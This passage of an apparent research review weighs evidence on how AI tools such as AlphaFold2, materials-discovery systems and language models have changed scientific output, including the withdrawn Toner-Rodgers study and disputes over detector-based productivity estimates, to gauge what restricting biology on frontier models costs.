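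Hill and Stein also made a second comparison that more closely resembles a restriction. DeepMind's database left out proteins with fewer than 15 amino acids, so they compared short proteins just above the cutoff with those just below it. Research on the proteins with predictions rose about 14-fold relative to the others. The direction agrees with the main result, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, with a plausible range for 2024 of 2-fold to 200-fold.

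Hill and Stein detected no increase in early drug research within three years. They counted published tests of whether a small molecule acts on a given protein, an early step in finding a drug. Tests on previously unsolved proteins rose by about 2 percent relative to the others, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the margin of error runs from roughly 22 percent fewer tests to 34 percent more, so the true effect could be as large as the one on basic research. Companies also keep many of these tests secret. The result is therefore only weak evidence that there was no effect.

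### How users can submit more while the total stays flat

Studies that compare AlphaFold2 users with non-users have produced more favourable results. In *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (2025), David Ampudia Vicente and George Richardson of the Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group, analysed 5 million papers, patents and other records. Researchers who built on AlphaFold2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49 percent higher than a baseline of other structural biologists. Their structures also tended to be less like those already known. Google DeepMind supported the work. The Lab says on its project page that it "was commissioned" to do the study, but states that it kept control of the methods and conclusions.

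This conflicts less with a flat total than it seems to. According to Sun and colleagues, about 20 percent of the structures deposited in 2024 came with papers that cite AlphaFold2. Even if AlphaFold2 caused the whole 45 percent increase, the laboratories behind those papers would have deposited 14 structures without it for every 20 they did deposit, and the field's total would have been only about 6 percent lower. A change of that size, spread over three years, would be easy to miss without a comparison group.

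Still, the true effect is probably below 45 percent because of selection bias. Suppose the 20 busiest of 100 laboratories deposit six structures a year and the rest deposit four. If only the busy ones adopt AlphaFold2, users will deposit 50 percent more than non-users even if it has no effect. The Lab tried to deal with this by matching users to non-users with similar records and controlling for fixed differences between researchers. But it acknowledges that it cannot rule out problems of timing, such as a laboratory adopting AlphaFold2 in the same year that it wins a large grant.

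Even when the tool works, the same pattern can appear because resources move between laboratories. A laboratory that gets ahead by using AlphaFold2 may attract students, grants and X-ray time that would otherwise have gone to another laboratory. Users then gain at the expense of non-users, and total output hardly changes.

*The Impacts of AI at Scale* (Yu, 2026) finds that AlphaFold2's users were not typical. Highly cited scientists were twice as likely as their less-cited peers to incorporate it successfully into their research. Yu's main analysis avoids this bias by comparing all structural biologists, whether or not they used the tool, with life scientists in other fields. The number of publications didn't change, but new projects by structural biologists received 10 percent more citations, and their publications in high-impact journals rose by 4 percent. Citations may partly reflect fashion,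 since papers near a famous breakthrough attract attention. The unchanged number of publications fits the flat count of structures and isn't far from the Lab's own figure of 2.5 percent more papers per researcher, so the 45 percent figure looks like the outlier.

### Broader research or narrower

If AlphaFold2 mostly changed what scientists work on, it matters how their choices changed. Yu finds that structural biologists shifted away from their original line of research. According to Hill and Stein, Qian's *AI in the Lab* (2026) finds more specifically that experimenters turned away from proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well, especially when few other scientists needed the structure. That shift is desirable because it saves money on experiments whose answers are already available. Hill and Stein saw almost no such shift in the field as a whole, but Qian looked within narrow classes of protein,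 where a small shift is easier to see.

Mohnen and Gans are more worried. They measured how much of each of 530,495 proteins AlphaFold2 predicts with reasonable confidence, and tested whether experiments after 2021 moved towards the well-predicted ones. Going from no usable prediction to a complete one raised deposits of experimental structures by 41 percent. The increase came from further structures of proteins that already had one, which rose by 64 percent and often showed the protein in a new shape or with another molecule attached. The number of proteins getting a first structure didn't rise, and structures with a fold unlike anything in the archive fell by 62 percent.

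The 41 percent figure is another relative effect, and it compares two extremes, whereas the average protein already has usable predictions for 87 percent of its length. The difference between the best-predicted and worst-predicted quarters of proteins is 14 percent. AlphaFold2 also can't explain the whole drop in first structures, because a test on earlier years showed that part of it had begun before AlphaFold2 existed.

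These numbers are a concern because developers train the next prediction system on experimental data. If laboratories use AlphaFold2 to study familiar proteins in more detail, later systems will learn more about those proteins and little about the unexplored regions, and no single laboratory has much reason to care about that.

Sun and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same archive. The share of projects on proteins unlike any already in the archive had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline stopped after AlphaFold2, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 percentage points above the old trend. The change was concentrated among papers that cite AlphaFold2 and among proteins whose structures it predicts with confidence.

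Sun and colleagues compare the field with a straight-line projection of its own past, so their result depends on the assumption that the decline would have continued without AlphaFold2. Mohnen and Gans compare well-predicted proteins with badly predicted ones in the same years, which removes anything that affected the whole field, including any general boost to exploration from AlphaFold2 itself. They also try to adjust for the spread of cryo-electron microscopy, an imaging method that made it possible to study many large proteins that are hard to crystallise. I can't say with confidence which result is right, so the effect on the breadth of experiments should count as unsettled. The evidence that other biologists turned towards proteins without an experimental structure is firmer.

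### What carries over to general research models

AlphaFold2 does one well-defined task, and researchers could check its answers against decades of experiments. A general model such as Claude may help a biologist read papers, write code, plan experiments and design molecules, so the 22 percent figure from one study of protein papers is not a reliable estimate of the productivity gain from such a model.

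The comparison in these studies is also the wrong one for estimating g, the productivity lost relative to the best tool still allowed. The studies measure what happened when scientists got predictions far better than any they had before. A biologist who loses access to Fable 5 can still use Opus 5, and the gap between those two models is probably much smaller than the gap between AlphaFold2 and its predecessors in 2020.

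DeepMind never restricted AlphaFold2 the way Anthropic restricts biology on Fable. (Its successor, AlphaFold 3, did come out in 2024 on a limited, non-commercial server.) The closest DeepMind came with AlphaFold2 was leaving viral proteins out of the public database for safety reasons, but virologists could still run the published code themselves. Hill and Stein also leave viral proteins out of their main analysis, so their results don't measure how the omission affected research. Access to AlphaFold2's predictions is also harder to revoke, because anyone who downloaded them still has them, whereas a company can quickly switch off a model on its own servers.

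AlphaFold2 won its developers a share of a Nobel Prize, yet Yu found no change in the number of papers structural biologists published, and the number of experimental structures stayed about level. The clearest effects were on which proteins people studied. If restricting a general model also mainly affects what scientists study, output may hold steady even as they drop projects that the model would have made feasible.

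The effects also took years to build up. Sun and colleagues find that adoption of AlphaFold2 followed an S-shaped curve, with fast early growth that later levelled off. If a new tool is delayed by six months and scientists then take it up at the same pace, every later stage of adoption also arrives six months late. The eventual loss is therefore closer to six months of the tool's benefit at its mature level than to the small benefit its few early users would have gained. General models are different because a newer model often replaces them within months, before use of any one of them has levelled off. For those, what matters is the field's adoption of AI as a whole, which a restriction delays only if scientists who lose one model stop learning to work with the others.

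## Materials and chemistry, including a withdrawn productivity study

The AlphaFold studies don't show whether total research grew, and they trace the benefits only a short way towards finished products. For about six months, a paper by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) seemed to answer both questions for materials science. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) reported a randomised trial with 1,018 scientists at one large American company. MIT has since disowned the paper, and its results are not reliable evidence. The case still matters because the results spread widely and were the kind needed to estimate the loss from a restriction.

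### The trial that Toner-Rodgers described

Toner-Rodgers did not name the company. Its scientists supposedly had an AI tool trained on the structures and properties of known materials. A scientist entered the properties a product needed, such as how strongly the material should bend light, and the tool proposed recipes. The scientist then chose which ones to make and test.

The company was said to have introduced the tool to 221 teams in three waves, about six months apart, starting in May 2022. It supposedly chose the order at random, so the teams still waiting could serve as a comparison group. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and, more than a year later, produced 17 percent more product prototypes. Output supposedly rose 81 percent among the best tenth of scientists and hardly at all among the bottom third, and 82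 percent of all scientists were said to be less satisfied with their work.

Anyone using the formula for L could have calculated the pass-through, b, from these results. If 44 percent more materials led to 17 percent more prototypes, b was about 0.4. Toner-Rodgers called the study the first causal evidence of AI's effect on real-world research and development, so there was little to check that estimate against.

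### From praise to disavowal

Two of the best-known economists at MIT endorsed the work. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize, called it "fantastic", and David Autor said he was "floored". *Nature*, *The Atlantic* and the *Wall Street Journal* covered it. According to the author's website, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, one of the field's top journals, had asked for a revised version, which usually means a paper has a fair chance of being published.

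Dugan and Lahart (2025) report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that Charles Elkan, a computer scientist who had worked at Amazon and Goldman Sachs, wrote to Acemoglu and Autor on 5 January 2025 with doubts about the study. Elkan thought the tool sounded too good for 2022. He knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and wondered why either would keep such a success secret. At the end of January, Corning filed a complaint about the web address corningresearch.com, which Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered. Autor and Acemoglu took the case to MIT's disciplinary committee in February.

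While the committee worked in confidence, the paper gained influence. On 10 January, five days after Elkan's email, Daniel (2025) wrote in *Will AI help or hurt workers?*, a notice from MIT's humanities and social sciences school, that the two professors had "raved about" the research. Toner-Rodgers presented it at a materials science workshop in March. The paper then reached the US Congress's research service and the president of the European Central Bank.

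On 16 May 2025, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT had told the author to withdraw the preprint (a paper posted online before peer review). When the author did not, MIT asked the website hosting it to mark it as withdrawn. Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion.

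MIT cited student privacy law and did not publish its review's findings. Other evidence suggests that the trial never took place. Corning and 3M told Dugan and Lahart that they had not run the experiment or shared data with Toner-Rodgers. An April 2024 draft had 421 teams, while later versions had 221. Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real and that only the agreement to use them was fake. The two denials do not quite rule out real data from another company, since Dow and DuPont may also be large enough to fit the description. But no company has come forward, and even by Toner-Rodgers's own account, a central document was forged.

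### What a careful reader could have noticed

Readers could spot some of the warning signs without knowing any chemistry. The company had supposedly run a huge trial on its own staff and then given the data to one student early in a doctorate, who published alone. *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by a writer with a background in materials science, asks why a company would go to such trouble and then hand over the data anonymously instead of publishing the findings itself. Anonymity alone is a weak signal, because economists often study companies they have agreed not to name.

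The reported output was also hard to believe. Each scientist supposedly discovered 0.56 materials a year, counting only those good enough to use in products. Even if four scientists shared credit for each material, the laboratory would have produced more than 140 a year. These materials were spread fairly evenly over metals, ceramics, polymers and biomaterials, which few companies study together on that scale.

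Nearly every result in the paper was clear and pointed the same way, whereas real trials of complicated work usually produce a few results that show no effect or make no sense. The paper reported that the new materials were better and more original, the patents more inventive and the products more radical. It also reported that the company laid off 3 percent of its researchers in the last month of the study, and that most of them were researchers it had identified as having poor judgment.

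Several numbers also did not fit together:

- One estimate in the appendix was 0.195 with a standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) of 0.105. The table marks it as significant at the 1 percent level, which requires an estimate about 2.6 times its standard error. This one is 1.9 times.
- Crystals supposedly made up 64 percent of the new materials. But about half the scientists worked on polymers and biomaterials, few of which form the orderly crystals that the paper's method requires, and biomaterials had the highest discovery rate.
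- The headline gains came from the last five months of the data, in early 2024. By then even the third wave should have had the tool for about nine months, so no teams without it remained as a comparison.

None of these problems proves fraud, but they were good reasons to ask for the data. Honest researchers sometimes mislabel tables, and a statistician can get some kind of estimate without a clean comparison group by relying on data from earlier months.

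Specialists could have seen more reasons for doubt. Toner-Rodgers claimed to have measured originality by comparing the atomic structure of each new crystal with those of more than 150,000 known ones. The blogger describes this as difficult even for experts, and doubts that one scale could cover such different materials. The blogger also admits to skipping the paper at first, because it seemed unsurprising that researchers with AI tools would get more done. Many readers probably made the same mistake, since people check a result less carefully when it is roughly what they expected.

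### Who corrected the record

The US Congressional Research Service acted fastest. In March 2025, its *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025) presented the trial as one of three studies. The other two found that AI helped less experienced workers most, while Toner-Rodgers found that it helped the best scientists most, and the service concluded that much was still unknown about who benefits. The service removed the trial and explained why in a version dated 16 May, the day of MIT's statement. It kept its conclusion about how much is unknown, although the two remaining studies agree with each other.

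Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) now opens with an editor's note about the MIT statement. The Innovation Growth Lab, which carried out the AlphaFold study with the 45 percent figure, had hosted a webinar on the paper and later replaced the recording with a note.

The European Central Bank's online text of its president's speech, *The transformative power of AI* (Lagarde, 2025), has no such note. The speech says that high performers benefit disproportionately when AI helps with complex tasks, and cites Toner-Rodgers for scientific research. Two other studies support the general point, but they concern running a business and investing, so the claim about scientists is now unsupported. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, also cited Toner-Rodgers in arguing that human-level AI could arrive by 2030.

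### The effect is unknown, which is different from zero

MIT's statement removes the evidence for a 44 percent gain without showing that the gain is zero. A real tool of this kind might do nothing for a company's scientists, or it might help them more than Toner-Rodgers claimed. Anyone who raised an estimate because of the paper should return it to its earlier value. The same applies to the pass-through of 0.4 and to the finding that the best scientists gain most, which sounds plausible and may well be true.

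That leaves no randomised trial in industrial materials research. The remaining evidence is mostly lists of materials that developers say their systems have discovered, which are easy to misread because "discovered" has several meanings. It can mean that a computer predicted a material and calculated that it should be stable. It can also mean that a laboratory then made the material, established that nobody had made it before, or found a use for it. Most of the large numbers in the news refer to computer predictions and stability calculations.

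### GNoME: 2.2 million predictions

A crystal is stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other compounds. Computers can estimate a crystal's stability before anyone makes it. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) described GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that proposes crystals and predicts their energies. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that appeared stable compared with known materials. About 380,000 still appeared stable after the new structures were also compared with one another.

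Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. This is good evidence that GNoME's predictions can be correct, but 736 out of 380,000 is not a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others. It is also little evidence of GNoME's contribution, since those laboratories made the structures without it.

The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found "scant evidence for compounds that fulfill the trifecta of novelty, credibility and utility". Many entries were small variations on known compounds, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce to use in any product. Cheetham and Seshadri did not test the materials, and they expected such a long list to contain some worthwhile ones. Their main criticism was that a chemist would struggle to find them.

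### The A-Lab: 41 compounds, and perhaps none of them new

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, physically made materials. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski and colleagues reported that the lab had attempted 58 compounds in 17 days and succeeded with 41. Robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and took an X-ray pattern of each product. Software then compared that pattern with the one expected for the target compound. If the two did not match, the system tried another recipe.

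In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the same X-ray data and concluded that none of the 41 was a new material. The most common problem was disorder. For a compound containing two metals, the computer usually predicts an ordered structure in which each metal has its own positions, but in a hot furnace the two often scatter randomly over the same positions. Leeman and colleagues thought that for about two thirds of the 41, the robots had probably made a disordered version that was already known. The two versions can give almost the same X-ray pattern, so software that looks only for the ordered one is likely to report a match even when the sample is disordered.

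The Berkeley team replied that it had aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory can do, and accepted that a human expert could analyse the X-ray patterns better. This is a fair defence of the robots, which did turn powders into compounds with little human help, but it does not justify the word "novel" in the title. A laboratory that makes known compounds cheaply is still useful, but an analyst should value it by the labour it saves rather than as a source of new compounds.

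### MatterGen: one material that a laboratory made and measured

Microsoft's MatterGen starts from a random arrangement of atoms and refines it step by step into a crystal with the properties a user asked for. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists it as more than twice as good as earlier methods at producing structures that are both new and stable, based on calculations.

In *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (2025), Zeni and colleagues also described one laboratory test. They asked MatterGen for a material with a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals, and collaborators made one of its suggestions, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. Its measured resistance was 169 gigapascals, about 15 percent below the target. The team noted that the two metals were mixed over the same positions in the crystal. Mikkel Juelsholt, a chemist, then argued that the product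 was a disordered oxide reported in 1972 and included in MatterGen's training data.

If Juelsholt is right, the measurement is still valid, and the material's stiffness is still close to the target. But MatterGen would have returned a material from its training data, which a search engine could also do. Either way, one sample is far too few to show how often MatterGen's suggestions work.

### Results with better checks

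Claims about new materials are easier to trust when the last step measures a property people want. Whether a molecule emits laser light, for example, is much less ambiguous than whether a powder is new. In 2024, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues reported a search by laboratories on three continents for organic materials that emit laser light. Software chose which molecules to try, and robots assembled them from standard building blocks. The search produced 21 materials that performed as well as the best then known. The team made a larger batch of a leading candidate and confirmed its performance in a thin film, the form a device would use.

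Chemical synthesis has a similar advantage, because a chemist can weigh the product of a reaction and see whether the yield went up. Stanford HAI's report includes ChemAgents among its 2025 systems. ChemAgents is a robotic chemist built by a team including the University of Science and Technology of China. It makes compounds and improves reaction conditions without step-by-step human direction, and it has worked on reactions driven by light. Its controller is Llama 3.1 70B, a general open-weight language model from 2024, so a restriction on the newest closed models would not have stopped this work.

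Verified successes are still few compared with the number of predictions. Stanford HAI says the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries across all of science is short, partly because experiments are expensive. Experiments are also slow, and scientists will not test a machine's suggestion without some reason to think it will work.

### Why a count of candidates says little about value

The next table follows a laboratory that can try 200 materials a year. All its numbers are invented.

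| Materials in one year (invented numbers) | Without the AI tool | With the AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Judged stable | 400 | 200,000 |
| Tried in the laboratory | 200 | 200 |
| Made successfully | 80 | 100 |
| Made and new | 40 | 40 |
| New and useful | 4 | 5 |

The tool multiplies the number of proposals by 1,000, to a million, and the number of useful materials by 1.25. Without it, the laboratory would find one fewer useful material a year. Calculating that loss requires knowing how many candidates survive each step. For GNoME, nobody knows what share of the 380,000 candidates a laboratory could make, let alone use, so those numbers cannot go into the formula as a productivity gain.

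The loss also depends on how fast the laboratory can work. Suppose robots let it try 2,000 materials a year, and the success rates stay the same. Without the tool, it runs out of stable candidates after 400 and finds 8 useful materials. With the tool, it finds 50. Restricting the same AI model now means losing 42 useful materials a year instead of 1. Long lists of predictions have little value while testing is the bottleneck, but they could become much more valuable if laboratories like the A-Lab become able to check their own results properly.

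## Do scientists who use language models produce more?

Unlike AlphaFold, the language models that Anthropic and OpenAI restricted in 2026 help with many kinds of work, so their effect could show up in almost anything a scientist publishes. Several teams have looked for this effect by counting papers, with headline results ranging from 15 percent more papers to about three times as many. Most of these numbers are probably too high, and none measures what a scientist would lose if one model became unavailable.

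### The estimate from 2.1 million preprints

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). Nobody records which scientists use ChatGPT, so the team inferred it from their writing. They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, rewrite abstracts from before 2023, and built a detector from the differences in word choice between the originals and the rewrites. They counted an author as an adopter from the month of the author's first flagged abstract. They then compared the change in each adopter's monthly output with the change for similar authors who had no flagged abstracts.

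Scientists who adopted language models increased their output by 36.2 percent on arXiv, 52.9 percent on bioRxiv and 59.8 percent on SSRN, relative to non-adopters. On bioRxiv, the increase was 89.3 percent for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and 40.0 percent for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This difference fits the idea that the models mostly saved people the work of writing in a foreign language.

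Kusumegi and colleagues state that they "do not provide causal identification", because scientists choose whether and when to start using AI.

### Why a busy month looks like adoption

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, pointed out that the detector tends to date adoption to months with more papers, and would do so even if scientists took up AI at random. Suppose each paper has a 20 percent chance of being flagged. A month with one paper then has a 20 percent chance of containing a flagged paper. A month with three papers has a 48.8 percent chance, because the chance that none of them is flagged is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2 percent. For *n* papers and a flag rate of *p*, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

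The lasting rise comes from the study's baseline, the month before adoption, rather than from one busy month. The baseline month cannot contain a flagged paper, because adoption would then have started earlier, so it tends to have fewer papers than usual. The next table follows an imaginary author who never uses AI and writes either one or three papers each month, with equal probability.

| Month | Average number of papers |
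|---|---|
| Month before "adoption" | 1.78 |
| Month of "adoption" | 2.42 |
| Every later month | 2.00 |

This author's output seems to rise by 12 percent and stay there, although nothing has changed. The false rise is larger when output varies more from month to month. Renault and colleagues show that it reaches 25 percent at this flag rate under the standard statistical model for random counts. A perfect detector would not fix this, because genuine AI use is also more likely to appear in a month with more papers.

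The original chart left out the month of adoption. When Renault and colleagues reran the original code with that month included, the chart showed a sharp spike in output, as their explanation predicts. They also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 100,000 authors whose output had no trend and who gained nothing from AI. When they dated adoption from the first flagged paper, 99.8 percent of tests showed a statistically significant rise in output, compared with 4.9 percent when they dated it at random, which is about the rate expected by chance.

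Finally, they rebuilt the arXiv part of the study and tried three placebo tests, in which the supposed sign of adoption had nothing to do with AI. Their results, given as percentages instead of logarithms, were:

| Supposed sign of adoption | Average apparent rise in output |
|---|---|
| A flag from the AI detector (their copy of the original study) | 43% |
| The word "data", "paper" or "find" in an abstract (average of three tests) | 45% |
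| A random flag on 10, 20 or 30 percent of papers (average of three tests) | 35% |
| A flag from the AI detector before ChatGPT existed | 12% |

This method yields about the same estimated gain for putting the word "data" in an abstract as for using a language model. The journal *PNAS* has since published the comment, according to RITM, Renault's research centre at Paris-Saclay.

### How much of the rise survives

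Kusumegi and colleagues published a reply in August 2026, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*. They accept that the bias exists but say it is too small to explain their result. Flagging more papers at random creates a bigger false rise, so a fair test flags the same share at random as the detector does, 14.7 percent. In that test, the rise measured with the detector was still about 13 percent larger than the one from random flags. With a stricter definition of AI use, it was 20 percent larger.

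The two teams' numbers are similar, but their conclusions differ. Renault and colleagues found a false rise of 17 percent when they randomly flagged a tenth of papers, and 36 percent when they flagged a fifth. That suggests a false rise of roughly 26 percent at the detector's own rate. Removing this from the 43 percent in their copy of the study leaves about 14 percent, close to the reply's 13. More than half of the original effect was therefore probably an artefact, so it is hard to see why the reply calls the bias "small relative to the measured association". Kusumegi and colleagues do have an argument that the remaining effect is larger. Random flags also tend to pick out prolific authors, who were more likely to have really adopted AI, so part of the "false" rise could be genuine.

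The reply adds four methods that avoid the quiet-month problem, and all four show a positive association. In one, the team compared the output of authors with flagged papers in 2023 between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2024. It rose by 17.3 percent, but without a comparison group, this figure includes any general growth in posting. In another, the team compared adopters with a group that included future adopters, who have the same quiet months, and found a rise of 7 percent. That is probably too low if AI does help, because the future adopters' own gains would shrink the difference between the groups. None of the methods showed a rise in data from before ChatGPT.

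Users' output therefore probably grew faster than that of similar non-users, but by closer to 10 or 15 percent than the 36 percent first reported for arXiv. Nobody has shown that AI caused the difference. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of this research, reaches the same conclusion. Renault and colleagues rebuilt only the arXiv data, so the size of the bias is unknown for bioRxiv, which covers the research closest to the work that biology safeguards block.

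### Other comparisons of users with non-users

*Can GenAI Improve Academic Performance?* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2025) studied journal articles in psychology and the social sciences, matching 8,120 apparent AI users to 24,360 non-users with similar careers and publication records. Users published 15 percent more papers than non-users in 2023 and 36 percent more in 2024, relative to 2022, and their papers appeared in journals with slightly higher impact factors.

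The team counted an author as a user if words that became much more common after ChatGPT made up a larger share of the author's titles and abstracts in 2023 and 2024 than in the two years before. This method probably causes a bias like the one Renault and colleagues found. Suppose one of the words turns up by chance in 5 percent of abstracts. An author who had never used any of them before, and who published two papers in 2023 and 2024, would have a 10 percent chance of counting as a user. An author with six papers would have a 26 percent chance. People who published more would therefore be more likely to count as users, whether or not they used AI. Filimonovic and colleagues varied the word list, the cut-offs and the matching, but none of these checks removes the problem. The team matched users and non-users on their output before ChatGPT, so the similar output of the two groups in those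 years is not evidence against the bias.

A much larger study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to identify papers that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who did not, and received 4.84 times more citations. Most of that AI was older machine learning, such as software that classifies images, so the study is only weak evidence about chatbots.

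The main weakness of the study by Hao and colleagues is selection bias. They still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish the cause. Scientists with more papers may also be more likely to be counted as AI users by chance. According to Filimonovic and colleagues, an earlier version of the study counted anyone with at least one AI paper as a user. Only 0.75 percent of the papers used AI. If those papers were scattered at random, a scientist with 5 papers would have a 4 percent chance of being counted as a user, and one with 50 papers a 31 percent chance. That earlier version found that users published 67.4 percent more papers, so the estimated gain seems to depend heavily on the method of comparison.

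As with AlphaFold, a field's total output is a useful check on the gains that individual users seem to make. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*. The number of papers grew faster after 2022 in computer science and physics, and they attribute this to language models. In the health and life sciences, the number jumped in 2023, but they think this was mostly a recovery from a slow 2022 after the pandemic. So there is no clear sign that language models raised total output in biology, although a rise of a few percent would be easy to miss.

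### Whether AI makes research narrower

Hao and colleagues also reported that AI "contracts" science. They used software to place papers on a map of topics, took random batches of papers with and without AI, and measured how far each batch spread from its centre. The AI batches spread 4.63 percent less. Papers that built on the same AI study cited one another 22 percent less than papers that built on the same non-AI study, which suggests less of the exchange that develops a new field.

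These figures compare two groups of papers, so they do not show that science as a whole became narrower. Papers that share a method would also tend to resemble each other anyway. Hao and colleagues found that AI work is concentrated in areas with plentiful data. This is a plausible reason for concern, because a scientist who switches to AI may abandon a question with little data, but the same scientist might otherwise have worked on another crowded topic.

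Bekkerman and colleagues measured how much the wording of randomly chosen papers overlaps, and found almost no change in the range of topics in physics or mathematics. Computer science narrowed, but it had been narrowing steadily since well before 2022. The health and life sciences appeared to narrow sharply after 2022, mostly because many papers now contain the same standard paragraphs on licences and author contributions. When the team removed 105 stock phrases, most of this apparent narrowing disappeared. The method doesn't separate AI users from other scientists, so it could miss a narrowing that affects only the users.

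Kusumegi and colleagues found signs of broader reading. After Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books there 26.3 percent more often, relative to people who came from Google. They also opened newer and less-cited work. This comparison does not depend on the AI detector, so the objection about busy months does not apply. So far, there is only weak evidence that language models have narrowed science.

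### A randomised trial of AI feedback

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, avoided selection bias by choosing at random who got help from AI. They took 31,020 manuscripts posted to arXiv in the first half of 2024. For about half of them, they emailed the authors a link to a language model's feedback on their manuscript, including a review, alternative titles and a grammar check. They did not contact the other authors.

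Over the next month, authors in the feedback group posted 0.044 revised versions per manuscript, compared with 0.039 in the other group. This is a 12.55 percent increase from a low base, or about 78 extra revisions across the feedback group's 15,542 manuscripts. The effect was concentrated among early-career authors, those with fewer well-cited papers and those outside English-speaking countries. Among authors who had shown little sign of using AI before, those who received the feedback also used AI slightly more in their writing over the following year.

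Because assignment was random, the trial is good evidence that the emails caused the extra revisions. It is much weaker evidence that the AI's advice caused them, because any email about a paper might remind its author to fix a known mistake. Wang and colleagues considered sending the other group an email without feedback, but worried that people would treat it as spam. They looked at what authors changed and found tentative signs of more substantive revisions. The effect on people who read the feedback is probably larger than the average effect, which includes everyone who ignored the email.

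The trial did not measure whether the papers improved or whether anyone wrote more. It also cannot show what scientists lose under a restriction, because authors in both groups could ask ChatGPT for feedback at any time.

### Why a paper count is a poor measure of value

Estimating the value of additional research from a rise in the number of papers assumes that each extra paper is worth as much as an average one. Kusumegi and colleagues found a reason to doubt this. Among papers without signs of AI use, those with more complex prose were more likely to have reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among AI-assisted papers, the relationship reversed, and complex prose was a sign of weaker work. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

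*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* rose by 42 percent after ChatGPT appeared, and that AI-assisted writing accounts for nearly all of the increase. Editors invited revised versions of 11.9 percent of manuscripts with little or no AI writing, but only 3.2 percent of those that AI had mostly written. Some manuscripts were apparently still awaiting a decision. If those fare like the rest, the figures will be closer to 13 and 5 percent, still a wide gap.

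When Gartenberg and colleagues compared manuscripts by the same author, the link between AI writing and rejection was no longer statistically significant. The link may therefore exist because authors with weaker papers rely on AI more, not because AI makes papers worse. Either way, the extra manuscripts are clearly worth less to the journal than average ones. If output rises by 15 percent and each additional paper is worth a quarter of an ordinary one, the value of research rises by about 4 percent.

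Scientists also have reasons for publishing that have little to do with a paper's value. Gartenberg and colleagues found that AI writing increased more at business schools that had previously changed where they published in response to an influential list of top journals. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (2026) describes how papers could become less developed even without such pressure. In its theoretical model, AI makes an hour of research more productive, so scientists spend fewer hours refining a result that is already good enough to publish. The model also shows that if AI helps researchers recognise their best projects early, they become choosier about which ones to develop, a benefit that counting papers would miss.

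### Why results from 2023 and 2024 say little about late 2026

The studies of language models mostly measured help with writing, because they identified users by detecting traces of AI in prose. A chemist who used AI to analyse data and then wrote the paper alone would count as a non-user. The restrictions of 2026 block requests about subjects such as molecular design but allow most ordinary editing. A biologist who loses access to Fable 5 can still get help with English from Opus or an open-weight model, and either will probably do it better than the models of 2023 did. Even if AI caused the full 52.9 percent on bioRxiv, very little of it would be lost under a restriction like Anthropic's.

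A small effect in those years does not rule out a larger loss now. The data in Kusumegi and colleagues' original study end in June 2024, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The team expected later effects to be much larger, and says in its reply that any estimate applies to only one generation of models. Use is also changing within months. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), authors disclosed substantive use of AI in about 1 percent of mathematics preprints in March 2026, and in 14 percent of a sample from the first 20 days of August.

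## AI research assistants and agents in laboratory science

Several groups have built AI systems that help with scientific work, such as choosing drug targets or designing molecules, and have tested some of the systems' suggestions in a laboratory. A few worked, but it is hard to tell how many of these ideas scientists would have reached without AI, or how soon.

### From a question to an experiment

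*Quo Vadis?* (2026) separates AI assistants from agents, which break a large goal into smaller tasks and carry on for longer without supervision. Robin, an agent system from the research organisation FutureHouse, is a good example of how they work. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, gave it the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a major cause of blindness. The work then went as follows:

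1. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might contribute to the disease, each with a laboratory test.
2. A language model compared the proposals in pairs and ranked them. Robin settled on helping certain cells at the back of the eye to swallow debris, which they do less well in patients.
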